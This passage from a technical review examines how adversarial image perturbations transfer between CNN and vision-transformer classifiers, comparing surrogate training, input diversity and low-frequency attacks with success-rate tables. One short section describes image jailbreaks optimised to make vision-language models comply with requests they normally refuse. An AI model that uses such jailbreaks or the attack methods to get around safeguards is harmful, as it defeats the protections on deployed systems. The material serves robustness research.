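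Architectural similarity predicts attack success even less well when the surrogate is a ViT. In the benchmark, TGR, which limits extreme gradients inside the transformer's layers, had a success rate of 80.3 per cent on VGG-16 but 61.3 per cent on PiT, another transformer. ATA, which targets a ViT's patches and attention, had a success rate of 87.0 per cent on VGG-16 but 8.4 per cent on Swin, also a transformer. VGG-16 is an easy target for almost every attack, so these rates reflect the target model's weakness as well as its similarity to the surrogate.

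Transfer rates within an architecture family vary for similar reasons. In an April 2026 medical-imaging study, transfer was 91 to 93 per cent among ViTs and 72 to 82 per cent among CNNs. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, a momentum attack averaged only 41 to 58 per cent between transformers, but these differed much more in design than ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 do.

### Targeted attacks

After ten years of work, targeted transfer still lags far behind untargeted transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS has an untargeted success rate of 90.6 per cent on the ViT, but a targeted success rate of only 13.0 per cent, even with many more steps. An attack that directly raises the target label's raw score had a targeted success rate of 2.4 per cent on the ViT and 22.8 per cent on VGG-16.

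The best results in the benchmark are much higher. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step, reached 41.5 per cent on the ViT, 80.5 per cent on VGG-16 and 93.6 per cent on Visformer. Wang and colleagues single out a different method, Everywhere, as the best in its group, but L2T scored higher in their results on all seven undefended target models. Liu and colleagues' 2016 finding therefore still holds for many attacks, but targeted transfer to a different architecture is now possible.

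### What distorts a transfer rate

The budget is the easiest difference to overlook, because two studies can report the same attack and models but use different perturbation sizes. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful perturbations at 1/255 had almost no effect on other networks, while nearly all those at 8/255 did affect them. Shao and colleagues report that perturbations from ViTs transferred particularly well at large budgets, sometimes better than those from CNNs. Changing the budget can therefore change all the transfer rates and which surrogate looks best.

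Errors on clean images can raise a rate without any transfer. Suppose a target model gets a share $e$ of clean images wrong, and a perturbation fools it on a share $t$ of the rest. If the images it already got wrong stay wrong, the reported rate is

$$r = e + (1-e)\,t$$

The transfer matrix by Shao and colleagues shows the target model's total error rate. ShuffleNet, a small CNN in their study, misclassified 30.6 per cent of clean images, and ViT-L/16 misclassified 20.8 per cent. If a perturbation fooled each model on 20 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, the matrix would show error rates of about 44 per cent for ShuffleNet and 37 per cent for the ViT. Part of the apparent weakness of CNNs in the matrix therefore comes from errors they make even on clean images.

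The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how often an attack fooled the ViT on images it could otherwise classify correctly. If $e$ is roughly 10.2 per cent, Shaar and colleagues' average with no attack, then GI-FGSM's 15.7 per cent would mean that it succeeded on only about 6 per cent of those images, and BFA's 49.5 per cent would mean about 44 per cent. These estimates are approximate because the no-attack figure is averaged over several models and includes errors caused by the image encoder and decoder. But they suggest that BFA succeeded closer to seven times as often as GI-FGSM than three times.

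Defended models can make this problem worse. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all 27 gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7 and 49.7 per cent on an adversarially trained model, but between 7.5 and 68.4 per cent on the ViT. The defended model probably made many of these errors before the attack, so without its clean error rate, a score of 40 per cent could mean substantial transfer or almost none.

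Researchers can remove clean errors by selecting images that every model classifies correctly, as Wei and colleagues did for more than a dozen models. However, this also removes many difficult images, on which the correct label may have led by only a small margin. The remaining images are probably harder to attack, so transfer rates may be lower on them than on a random sample of images the target model classifies correctly. Mahmood and colleagues' method biases transfer rates upward, because it takes the best of three attacks for each pair of models, and an attacker who can't test the target model doesn't know which of the three to use.

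Differences in preprocessing can be mistaken for differences in architecture. The matrix by Mahmood and colleagues includes ViT-L/16 twice, once for 224-pixel images and once for 512-pixel ones. Perturbations from the smaller version fooled the larger on 64.5 per cent of images, and those from the larger fooled the smaller on 43.4 per cent. Both rates are well below the roughly 90 per cent between two ViTs of different depth at the same resolution. Resizing from 224 to 512 pixels stretches a perturbation 2.3 times. Resizing from 512 to 224 preserves only about 19 per cent of the energy of a perturbation with a flat spectrum, which may be why transfer in that direction is worse. The two versions also have different weights, so resizing may not explain the whole drop.

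Wang and colleagues warn about two less visible differences between studies. Some studies test perturbed images as floating-point numbers, but real image files store rounded values, so they recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG first. PNG keeps every rounded value, while JPEG compression changes the pixels again. They also note that newer standard weights for ResNets were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. Two papers can therefore use different networks under the name "ResNet-50".

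An average success rate also depends on which target models it includes. Shaar and colleagues report an average of 52.2 per cent for GI-FGSM from a ResNet-50, but this includes 100 per cent on the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the average is 46.2 per cent, and over the four transformers it is 29.6 per cent. Adding more ResNets would raise the overall average without improving transfer to a different kind of model.

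An attacker cannot tell from an average transfer rate whether a particular image will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that predicting this for an unknown target model is practically impossible. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so resending a failed image does not help. A transfer rate of 50 per cent therefore means that half the images always work and the rest always fail. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of images, but it may be too low for one who has a single attempt or who risks detection when an attempt fails.

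### Vision-language models

A vision-language model usually turns an image into vectors and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker can try to change what the model recognises in the image, or to control its response more broadly.

Attacks on recognition can transfer well, as Hu and colleagues' generic attack did to GPT-4o, though it worked far less often on Claude 3.7. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a broader kind of control by optimising images to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The images worked on the models used to compute them but rarely on others, except when the models were very closely related.

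*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation by comparing attacks on a model's input with attacks on its internal representations. Two models can compute the same function in different internal coordinates. Suppose one turns an image into the vector $(a, b)$ and uses the first number as its score, while another turns it into $(b, a)$ and uses the second. Any change to the image affects both scores equally. But adding $(1, 0)$ to each model's internal vector raises the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

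According to this account, an image optimised to control the language model acts much like an attack on the model's internal vectors, because the model receives the image as vectors. Such an attack should transfer only between models that arrange their vectors in similar ways. The experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* support this, and they include input-based attacks on vision-language models that did transfer. A similar arrangement of vectors would then matter more than a shared architecture, and even models with the same architecture may arrange their vectors differently.

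### When "transfers poorly" is accurate

Shaar and colleagues' phrase "transfers poorly across architectures" is accurate for a plain iterative attack crafted on a single CNN and tested on a standard ViT. At 16/255, such an attack fools the ViT on fewer than one image in ten, and the ViT might have misclassified some of those images anyway. The phrase is also fair for most targeted attacks between CNNs and ViTs and for GI-FGSM tested on the ViT, but it is hardly accurate for GI-FGSM tested on other CNNs.

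The claim that pixel-space perturbations transfer poorly across architectures is wrong for the best untargeted attacks at the same budget. BFA fools the ViT on about half of images and three other transformers on 72 to 86 per cent, and OPS exceeds 90 per cent on all four. Both attacks optimise pixel values directly. A more defensible claim is that pixel-space perturbations from CNNs usually transfer less well to standard ViTs than to other CNNs, with a gap ranging from about 8 percentage points for OPS to more than 30 for GI-FGSM.

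## Whether architecture or training limits transfer

When a perturbation made on a CNN fails on a ViT, the cause could be architecture, training, or both, because CNNs and ViTs usually differ in both. Even two networks with identical layers can respond very differently to the same perturbation if they were trained differently. Separating these causes requires comparisons that change one and hold the other fixed.

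### How much of an attack carries over

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target model's loss at the same image. If the attacker takes an l2 step of size $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target model's loss rises by about

$$g_t\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s, g_t)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A step of the same size along the target model's own gradient would raise its loss by $\epsilon\|g_t\|_2$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

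The cosine between two models' gradients can be small and still far above chance. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would be about 19 standard deviations above chance, so the models would have something in common, but the perturbation would have only one twentieth of the effect of the target model's own gradient.

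A large perturbation can make up for this. If the target model misclassifies an image after a step of l2 size 1 along its own gradient, it should also do so after a step of size 20 along the surrogate's gradient. Changing every colour value by 16/255 is enough, since the l2 norm is about 24, but changing each by 4/255 gives a norm of only about 6.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so transfer depends on how many signs match between the source and target models' gradients. If matches are equally likely where the target model's gradient is large and where it is small, the fraction of the effect that transfers is the share of matching signs minus the share of mismatches. A fraction of 0.05 requires matches at only 52.5 per cent of the colour values.

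The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole perturbation, which works poorly for ordinary networks. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, added random noise of at most 1/255 to ImageNet images and compared the gradients before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.90 for an ordinary ViT-B/16 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 16/255, an ordinary ResNet-50's gradient at the clean image may be a poor predictor of its gradient at the attacked image. Iterative attacks also follow a series of gradients rather than one, and a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

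### Theories of transfer

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) searched for many perpendicular directions that each fool a model. They found adversarial subspaces of about 25 dimensions, a large part of which two models could share. Two models may therefore have many perturbations in common even if their gradients are poorly aligned. This would fit the combined attack by Mahmood and colleagues, which produced perturbations that fooled both a CNN and a ViT on most images.

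*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) links transfer to the size of the target model's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the complexity of the surrogate. Simpler surrogates tend to have smoother losses, so an attack on them is less likely to end up at a peak in the loss that no other model has.

In a newer paper, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the surrogates and the targets as two distributions of models and prove a bound on transfer. An attack's failure on the targets can exceed its failure on the surrogates by at most the sum of two penalties. One penalty grows with the sharpness of the surrogates' loss around the attacked image, and the other with the difference between the two distributions. Their example of that difference is a ResNet-50 surrogate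 and a ViT target, which they describe as differing in both architecture and training strategy. Both differences go into the same penalty, so the bound doesn't show which matters more.

### The case for architecture

One argument that architecture limits transfer is that CNNs and ViTs are sensitive to different frequencies. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim et al., 2024) found that ViTs relied more than CNNs on low frequencies and on phase, which determines where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. A perturbation that puts most of its energy into fine detail would then leave much of what a ViT uses unchanged.

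Jiang and Chen's gradient measurements only partly support this. For each model, they computed the share of the gradient's log-scaled spectrum that lay in the upper half of the frequency range. Among eight ordinary ImageNet models, ViT-B/16 had the lowest share, at 0.37, compared with 0.55 for the ResNet-50. But Swin-B, also a transformer, had the same share as the ResNet-50, and Inception-v3, a CNN, had 0.39. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's share to 0.31, a larger change than replacing it with ViT-B/16. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the logarithm compresses large differences and Jiang and Chen averaged the gradients over many images before transforming them.

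Models may also rely on different parts of an image. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced each model's prediction. In one picture of a snake, a ResNet-18 relied on the belly and a Swin on the head and tail. They argue that these regions vary more between architectures than within one, and that a perturbation fitted to the belly will have little effect on a model that relies on the head.

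Their transfer rates broadly fit this. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, input diversity and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 90.4 per cent of images on DenseNet-121, 61.7 per cent on ResNet-101, 53.4 per cent on Visformer and 30.4 per cent on ViT-B. All the models had classified the clean images correctly. The attack succeeded more often on the two standard CNNs than on the transformers, but ResNet-101 was much harder to fool than DenseNet-121, even though its architecture is closer to the surrogate's.

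Heat maps can also change with training. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared two DenseNet-121s on a picture of an ostrich. The ordinary model relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Different attention regions therefore don't prove that architecture is responsible. Both studies illustrate these differences with selected pictures.

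Strong transfer within model families is still the best evidence that architecture limits transfer. Awad and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between ordinary versions of DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, of EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and of ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. But members of a family usually share a training recipe too, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training either.

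### The same architecture with different training

Jiang and Chen compared two ResNet-50 surrogates, one trained normally and one adversarially trained with PGD at 4/255. They ran the same momentum attack on both, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. The success rates count all images, including those the target model misclassified before the attack.

| Target model | Ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate | Robust ResNet-50 as surrogate |
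|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 82.3% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 68.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 66.9% |
| Average | 44.0% | 76.0% |

The attack optimises pixel values directly in both columns, and the two surrogates have the same filters and strides. Changing only the surrogate's weights raised the success rate on the ViT by 47 points. The gap remained when Jiang and Chen counted only images that each target model had classified correctly, with averages of 31.2 and 70.5 per cent, so errors on clean images do not explain it.

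The order of the targets also changed: the ViT was the hardest to fool with the ordinary surrogate but the second easiest with the robust one, for which ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, was the hardest. Perturbations made on the robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3 per cent of images, one percentage point less than for the ViT. If architectural distance set the limit on transfer, the ordinary ResNet-50 should have been much easier to fool than the ViT, because it has the same layers as the surrogate.

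The absolute success rates need some caution because they vary with the software library used. When Jiang and Chen repeated the robust surrogate's momentum attack on Swin-B with another library, which has different default settings, the success rate dropped from 68.6 to 42.2 per cent. The ordinary surrogate's rate dropped from 40.9 to 23.9 per cent. The robust surrogate did clearly better with both libraries, but changing the library made almost as much difference as changing the surrogate.

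### A little robustness is enough

Jiang and Chen measured how much adversarial training a surrogate needs with ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget. The table gives the momentum attack's success rates on 500 images, again at 16/255.

| Surrogate's training budget | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
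| 2/255 | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 62.6% |

Training against changes of only half a colour level raised the success rate on the ViT from about a third to more than 90 per cent. OPS, a much more complex attack, reached a similar 90.6 per cent from an ordinary ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, although the images and the exact ViT may differ.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, had already found this peak with targeted attacks. Their ResNet-50 surrogates had adversarial training under an l2 budget, and they ran each attack for 300 steps at 16/255. They used 1,000 images, each with a random target class. These are the results for the most effective loss they tried on ordinary surrogates, which raises the target label's raw score directly:

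| Surrogate's l2 training budget | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An l2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a colour level, but it raised targeted success on the ViT more than eightfold. CLIP's image encoder in this test was also a ViT, trained to match pictures with captions, and attacking it required a more robust surrogate than attacking the CNNs did.

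Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network still uses many of the features that ordinary networks use, while a strongly robust one ignores the fragile features, so attacks on it don't alter them. According to Jiang and Chen's summary, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which more adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to those of other models, which hurts transfer. Both explanations predict a peak in transfer at moderate robustness, but neither predicts one as low as 0.5/255.

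### When the target model is robust too

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures, including CNNs and ViTs, with a budget of 2/255. They tested transfer from four small architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image. The table gives the target models' average accuracy on 2,000 images attacked with a budget of 16/255, so a lower number means better transfer.

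| Surrogates | Ordinary target models | Robust target models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates outperformed ordinary ones by 35 points against robust targets but by only 6 against ordinary targets, far less than the 32 points that Jiang and Chen found. Several of the pairs of ordinary models came from the same family, and Awad and colleagues note that EfficientNet-B0 was an effective surrogate even without adversarial training, so their ordinary surrogates already had an advantage.

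Robust surrogates also had an advantage in transfer from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs. The evidence is weakest for transfer from one ViT to another, because the experiment included only one ViT surrogate architecture and one ViT target architecture. ViT-to-ViT transfer was also the only case that differed slightly from the general pattern.

Robust models make more errors on clean images, so their accuracy under attack makes them look more vulnerable than they are. The adversarially trained versions of the target architectures classified roughly 59 to 69 per cent of clean images correctly, and their accuracy under attack was 48.1 per cent. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates therefore had little effect on them, even at eight times the budget used in their training.

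Jiang and Chen's results include a more direct comparison between ordinary and robust networks of the same architecture. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 gave error rates of 37.4 and 34.0 per cent on two robust ResNet-50s. In another 500-image test, these robust networks misclassified about 35 and 29 per cent of clean images. This suggests the perturbations fooled them on only about 4 and 7 per cent of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. The same calculation for the ordinary ViT-B/16 gives about 19 per cent.

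Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 worked better on an ordinary ViT than on a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Part of the reason must be that robust networks are hard to fool with any perturbation, but the robust surrogates in the experiment by Awad and colleagues show that such networks can still be fooled at this budget. Li and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s trained with and without labels also suggests that training limits transfer, and it does not involve robustness.

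### Input diversity can help or hurt

Training also affects which attack methods work. At each step, the input diversity method shrinks the image to a random size, places it at a random position in a frame of the original size and takes the gradient through both changes. In Jiang and Chen's main experiment, the smallest size was 90 per cent of the original width. The method is similar to expectation over transformations but requires less computation because it uses one random draw per step. Many transfer attacks now include it by default.

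With input diversity at every step, the ordinary ResNet-50's average success rate over the four target models rose from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent. The robust ResNet-50's fell from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent but was still higher. The ordinary surrogate gained 13 to 16 points on each target, while the robust one lost 5 on Inception-v3, 7 on the ViT, 13 on Swin-B and 16 on ConvNeXt-B. Jiang and Chen call this the Scissors Effect because the gain and the loss both grow as the attack transforms the image more often, so the curves of the two changes separate like scissor blades.

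Whether input diversity helped or hurt transfer depended on the surrogate's training, not its architecture. On ImageNet, it hurt transfer from adversarially trained ResNets, ConvNeXts and ViTs but helped transfer from ordinary versions of all three. With ResNet-50 surrogates and Swin-B as the target, adversarial training at 0.5/255 was enough to turn a gain of 13.0 points into a loss of 5.5. With a ViT as the target, a clear loss appeared only at 2/255 and above.

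Input diversity changes both the size and the position of the image. Jiang and Chen separated the two changes with a variant that enlarges the image instead of shrinking it, and tested it on six surrogates and three target models.

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

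Resizing did about four times as much harm as shifting for robust surrogates, but both helped ordinary surrogates, with shifting helping more. Switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation, which blurs less, roughly halved the robust surrogate's drop, from 10.4 to 5.1 points.

### Noise and distortion in the gradient

Jiang and Chen explain the effect as a trade-off between bias and variance. They treat a surrogate's gradient as a signal, which is useful on other models, plus random noise. Averaging over transformed images removes some of the noise but also turns the signal in a slightly different direction. In their simplest model, the alignment between the attack and the signal is

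$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}} \ \text{ without input diversity}, \qquad \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}} \ \text{ with it}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of signal to noise in the original gradient, $c$ is the cosine between the signal before and after the transformation, and $k$ is the factor by which transforming and averaging multiply the noise relative to the signal. With $c = 0.95$ and $k = 0.07$, close to the values in their simulation, the alignment rises from 0.71 to 0.92 for the ordinary ResNet-50, which had a measured $\rho$ of about 1. For the robust one, which had a $\rho$ of about 37, the alignment falls from 0.99 to 0.95 because its gradient had almost no noise to remove and input diversity mostly distorts the signal.

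Measurements on real networks agree with part of this. Averaging over 20 transformed copies reduced gradient variance on all six ordinary ImageNet surrogates but increased it on eight of nine robust ones. The distortion was similar in the two groups. However, an actual attack uses one copy per step, and the distortion was much larger than in the simulation, with cosines of about 0.39 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.52 for the robust one, compared with 0.95 in the simulation.

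The ninth robust surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, is a problem for the account. Its gradient was noisy, like an ordinary network's, and averaging removed most of the noise, so input diversity should have helped. Instead, input diversity lowered transfer to Swin-B by 6.6 points. When Jiang and Chen put measured constants into a version of the model that allows for random transformations, it predicted that input diversity would reduce transfer from all seven held-out surrogates, but transfer improved for five of them. They present the account as a candidate rather than an established mechanism, which seems right.

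A cruder rule, based on how much a surrogate's gradient changes under slight noise, did better. Jiang and Chen set the rule's threshold and recorded their predictions before running the attacks. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven held-out ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all three datasets, it was right no more often than a prediction based only on whether the surrogate had adversarial training.

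The effect is much weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, robust surrogates lost 7 to 8 points when the attack transformed every image, while the ordinary surrogate showed little net change. On CIFAR-100 the effect nearly vanished. All seven surrogates changed by between −0.1 and +1.5 points, and the threshold rule was right for only three. Small images may leave less room for resizing to distort the gradient. But the CIFAR-100 target models were all robust, and on CIFAR-10 one robust surrogate lost 6.8 points against an ordinary target and gained 0.1 against a robust one. The target's training could therefore explain the CIFAR-100 result just as well as image size.

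Jiang and Chen tested only surrogates with l-infinity adversarial training, so the effect may differ for other kinds of robustness. Springer and colleagues used l2 training and included input diversity in all their attacks. If input diversity also hurts attacks from those surrogates, slightly robust surrogates can achieve higher targeted success rates than Springer and colleagues reported.

### What is left for architecture

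Among ordinary models, the differences between architectures remain large. An attacker who uses a basic attack to craft perturbations on an ordinary CNN will face the transfer gap that Mahmood and colleagues measured between ResNets and ViTs, whatever causes it.

But changing how a CNN surrogate is trained can narrow the gap. For untargeted attacks, slight adversarial training of the ResNet-50 surrogate brought success rates against both ViT and Swin-B to around 90 per cent, removing the ViT's apparent advantage. Strides, filter sizes and the sign step stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change. The result is easier to explain if training determines which features a surrogate relies on, and if a slightly robust CNN relies on more of the features that transformers use.

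Architecture matters more for targeted attacks. Using a surrogate trained at an l2 budget of 0.1, Springer and colleagues achieved a targeted success rate of 78.8 per cent on VGG-16 but only 33.4 per cent on the ViT. Making the surrogate more robust narrowed the gap, mostly because the attack became less successful on CNNs. Getting a ViT to give a particular wrong answer may require a closer match between its features and the surrogate's than getting it to give any wrong answer.

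Even this gap could come partly from training. Awad and colleagues found that the training method they used for CNNs made ViTs less accurate, so they trained the ViTs with a different optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image cropping. Researchers can train one architecture in two ways, as in the ResNet-50 experiments, but they cannot easily train a CNN and a ViT the same way and get good accuracy from both. The evidence that training affects transfer is therefore less confounded than the evidence that architecture does.

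## Whether low-frequency perturbations transfer and survive better

If fine texture makes pixel-space perturbations fragile and hard to transfer, smoother perturbations should survive resizing better and fool more models. Several groups have built attacks that produce smoother perturbations and report both benefits. But these attacks often differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as perturbation size or the number of resized copies they average over, either of which could explain the improvement.

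### Searching only the low frequencies

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still try random changes to an image and see which ones make the target model misclassify it. Most random changes to a large image don't fool the model, so this takes many attempts. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) proposed searching only low frequencies. The method uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, and searches only the waves below a fraction $r$ of the highest frequency. With $r = 1/8$, the search on a 224-by-224 image covers 28 by 28 waves in each colour channel, or one in 64. Random perturbations seemed most likely to fool the network when $r$ was around this value.

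They thought that CNNs are more sensitive to low frequencies because the patterns that define a class lie there. But the search might be easier simply because it covers 64 times fewer coefficients. Their attacker also queries the target model, so the result does not measure transfer from a surrogate.

### Equal numbers of coefficients at different frequencies

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks benefit from the low frequencies themselves or from searching a smaller space. They ran a momentum attack through four masks that kept the same number of DCT coefficients: the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. On 299-by-299 images, a typical mask kept 128 by 128 coefficients, or 18.3 per cent. If a smaller search space were enough, all four masks should have helped about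 equally.

The untargeted attacks used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and one or ten steps. The targets were NASNet (an ordinary CNN), an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and the same robust network behind the preprocessing from each of the top four defences in a 2017 competition. The low-frequency mask beat the other three throughout, so the size of the search space can't be the whole explanation. Whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target:

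| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | NASNet | Worse |
| Other ordinary CNNs | NASNet | No improvement |
| Robust network | Same network | Better with one step, similar with ten |
| Robust network | Same network behind preprocessing | Much better |
| Other networks, ordinary or robust | Robust network, with or without preprocessing | Better |

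Testing the same perturbation on the same network with and without preprocessing gives good evidence on survival. The defences were a trained denoiser, the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, a mixture of shifts, zooms and rotations, and a median filter. They added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, even though the attacker had not averaged over any of them when computing the perturbations. The mask did not restrict the perturbations to extremely smooth patterns, since it allowed waves with periods as short as 4.7 pixels. Those waves keep about 78 per cent of their height when a resize averages neighbouring pairs of pixels.

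Larger perturbations don't explain the gain either, at least for the one-step attack. The unrestricted version changes every colour value by the full budget, which gives the largest possible l2 norm. Masking can only reduce that norm, so the low-frequency version succeeded more often with a smaller perturbation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces a network's weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies, perhaps because it rarely produces low-frequency perturbations to train on. This fits the gradient measurements described earlier, in which adversarially trained ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. Ordinary networks share weaknesses at other frequencies too, so a frequency mask only limits the attacker. However, all the ordinary models in the experiment were CNNs, so it can't show whether low frequencies help a perturbation transfer from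 a CNN to a ViT.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared. Against an adversarially trained network at 8/255, unmasked perturbations from another robust network succeeded on 38.1 per cent of images. Keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 frequency coefficients reduced this to 28.8 per cent, and keeping only the lowest 8 by 8 reduced it to 25.4 per cent. Perturbations from an ordinary network succeeded on 14.4 per cent in all three cases, barely above the target's clean error rate of 12.9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think 32-pixel images are too small to have a wide range of frequencies. But if matching the target's sensitivity were enough to improve transfer, removing the high frequencies from the ordinary network's perturbations should have raised their success rate.

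Low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see than unrestricted ones with the same l-infinity budget. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16/255, perturbations limited to 128 by 128 low-frequency coefficients or fewer were visible while unrestricted ones were not, although the pictured objects remained recognisable. A comparison at equal visibility would have to give the low-frequency attack a smaller budget, which could reduce or remove its advantage.

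### Later tests of frequency-based attacks

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, confined a standard momentum attack to low frequencies and also report higher success, especially on adversarially trained models. The choice of band may matter much less when the attacker has the target's gradients. In one such case, the vision-language experiment in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, low and high frequencies worked about equally well.

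Attacking in the frequency domain does not guarantee better transfer. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) compared AutoAttack, which works on pixels, with a version of PGD that computes its gradients through a Fourier transform, both with a budget of 4/255. Averaged over pairs of different ImageNet models, AutoAttack succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time between ordinary models, compared with 32.8 per cent for the Fourier attack. Between robust models, the rates were 30.9 and 32.1 per cent. The Fourier attack was not limited to low frequencies as Sharma and colleagues' was, so this doesn't contradict their result.

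Kouni and colleagues also proposed their own attack, which reached 74.5 per cent between ordinary models and 63.4 per cent between robust ones. It uses Gabor patterns, which are waves confined to small regions of the image, and limits perturbations to an ellipsoid instead of a cube. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the cube of perturbations allowed at 4/255, but shapes of equal volume can allow changes of very different sizes. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, yet it allows a change ten times as large in one direction. The large gain could therefore come from bigger perturbations along the ellipsoid's long axes as well as from their structure.

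### How Latent Transfer Attack works

Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of choosing frequencies directly. The autoencoder's encoder compresses the photograph into a short code, the attack changes this code to raise the surrogate's loss, and the decoder rebuilds an image from the changed code. Shaar and colleagues argue that small changes to the code become smooth changes in the image, and that these exploit features shared across architectures.

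With $z$ for the code and $x' = \mathrm{Dec}(z)$ for the decoded image, the attack minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x'), y)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ |x'_i-x_i|-\epsilon\right)$$

The first term is the expectation over transformations, estimated from four random draws at each of 150 steps. Each draw resizes the image to between 224 and 288 pixels, picks a random interpolation method and crops near the centre. The sum penalises each of the $N$ colour values by the amount its change exceeds the budget of 16/255, with $\lambda = 10$. Every ten steps, the attack blurs the change to the code to suppress small artefacts.

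The penalty discourages large changes but still allows them. If every colour value exceeds the budget by 8/255, the penalty is only 0.31. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 10 to 1 per cent raises the loss by 2.3, so exceeding the budget can improve the attack's overall objective.

The code is also much smaller than the image, with 4,096 numbers compared with 196,608 colour values for a 256-by-256 image. Optimising the code therefore reduces the number of free dimensions as well as changing the frequencies, and Shaar and colleagues don't separate these two effects as Sharma and colleagues did.

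Of all the attacks compared, the paper's own produced perturbations whose power fell most steeply towards high frequencies. These perturbations were also more concentrated on the main object than the pixel-space ones, which spread over the whole picture.

### Success rates and perturbation size

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Latent Transfer Attack succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time on average and 71.3 per cent of the time on ViT-B/16. The average includes a 100 per cent success rate on the surrogate itself, and falls to 88.7 per cent without it. Its rate on ViT-B/16 is well above BFA's but below that of OPS, another pixel-space attack, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

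The size of the perturbations makes these rates hard to compare. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, so a higher value means a smaller change. For colour values between 0 and 1, a strict limit of 16/255 guarantees

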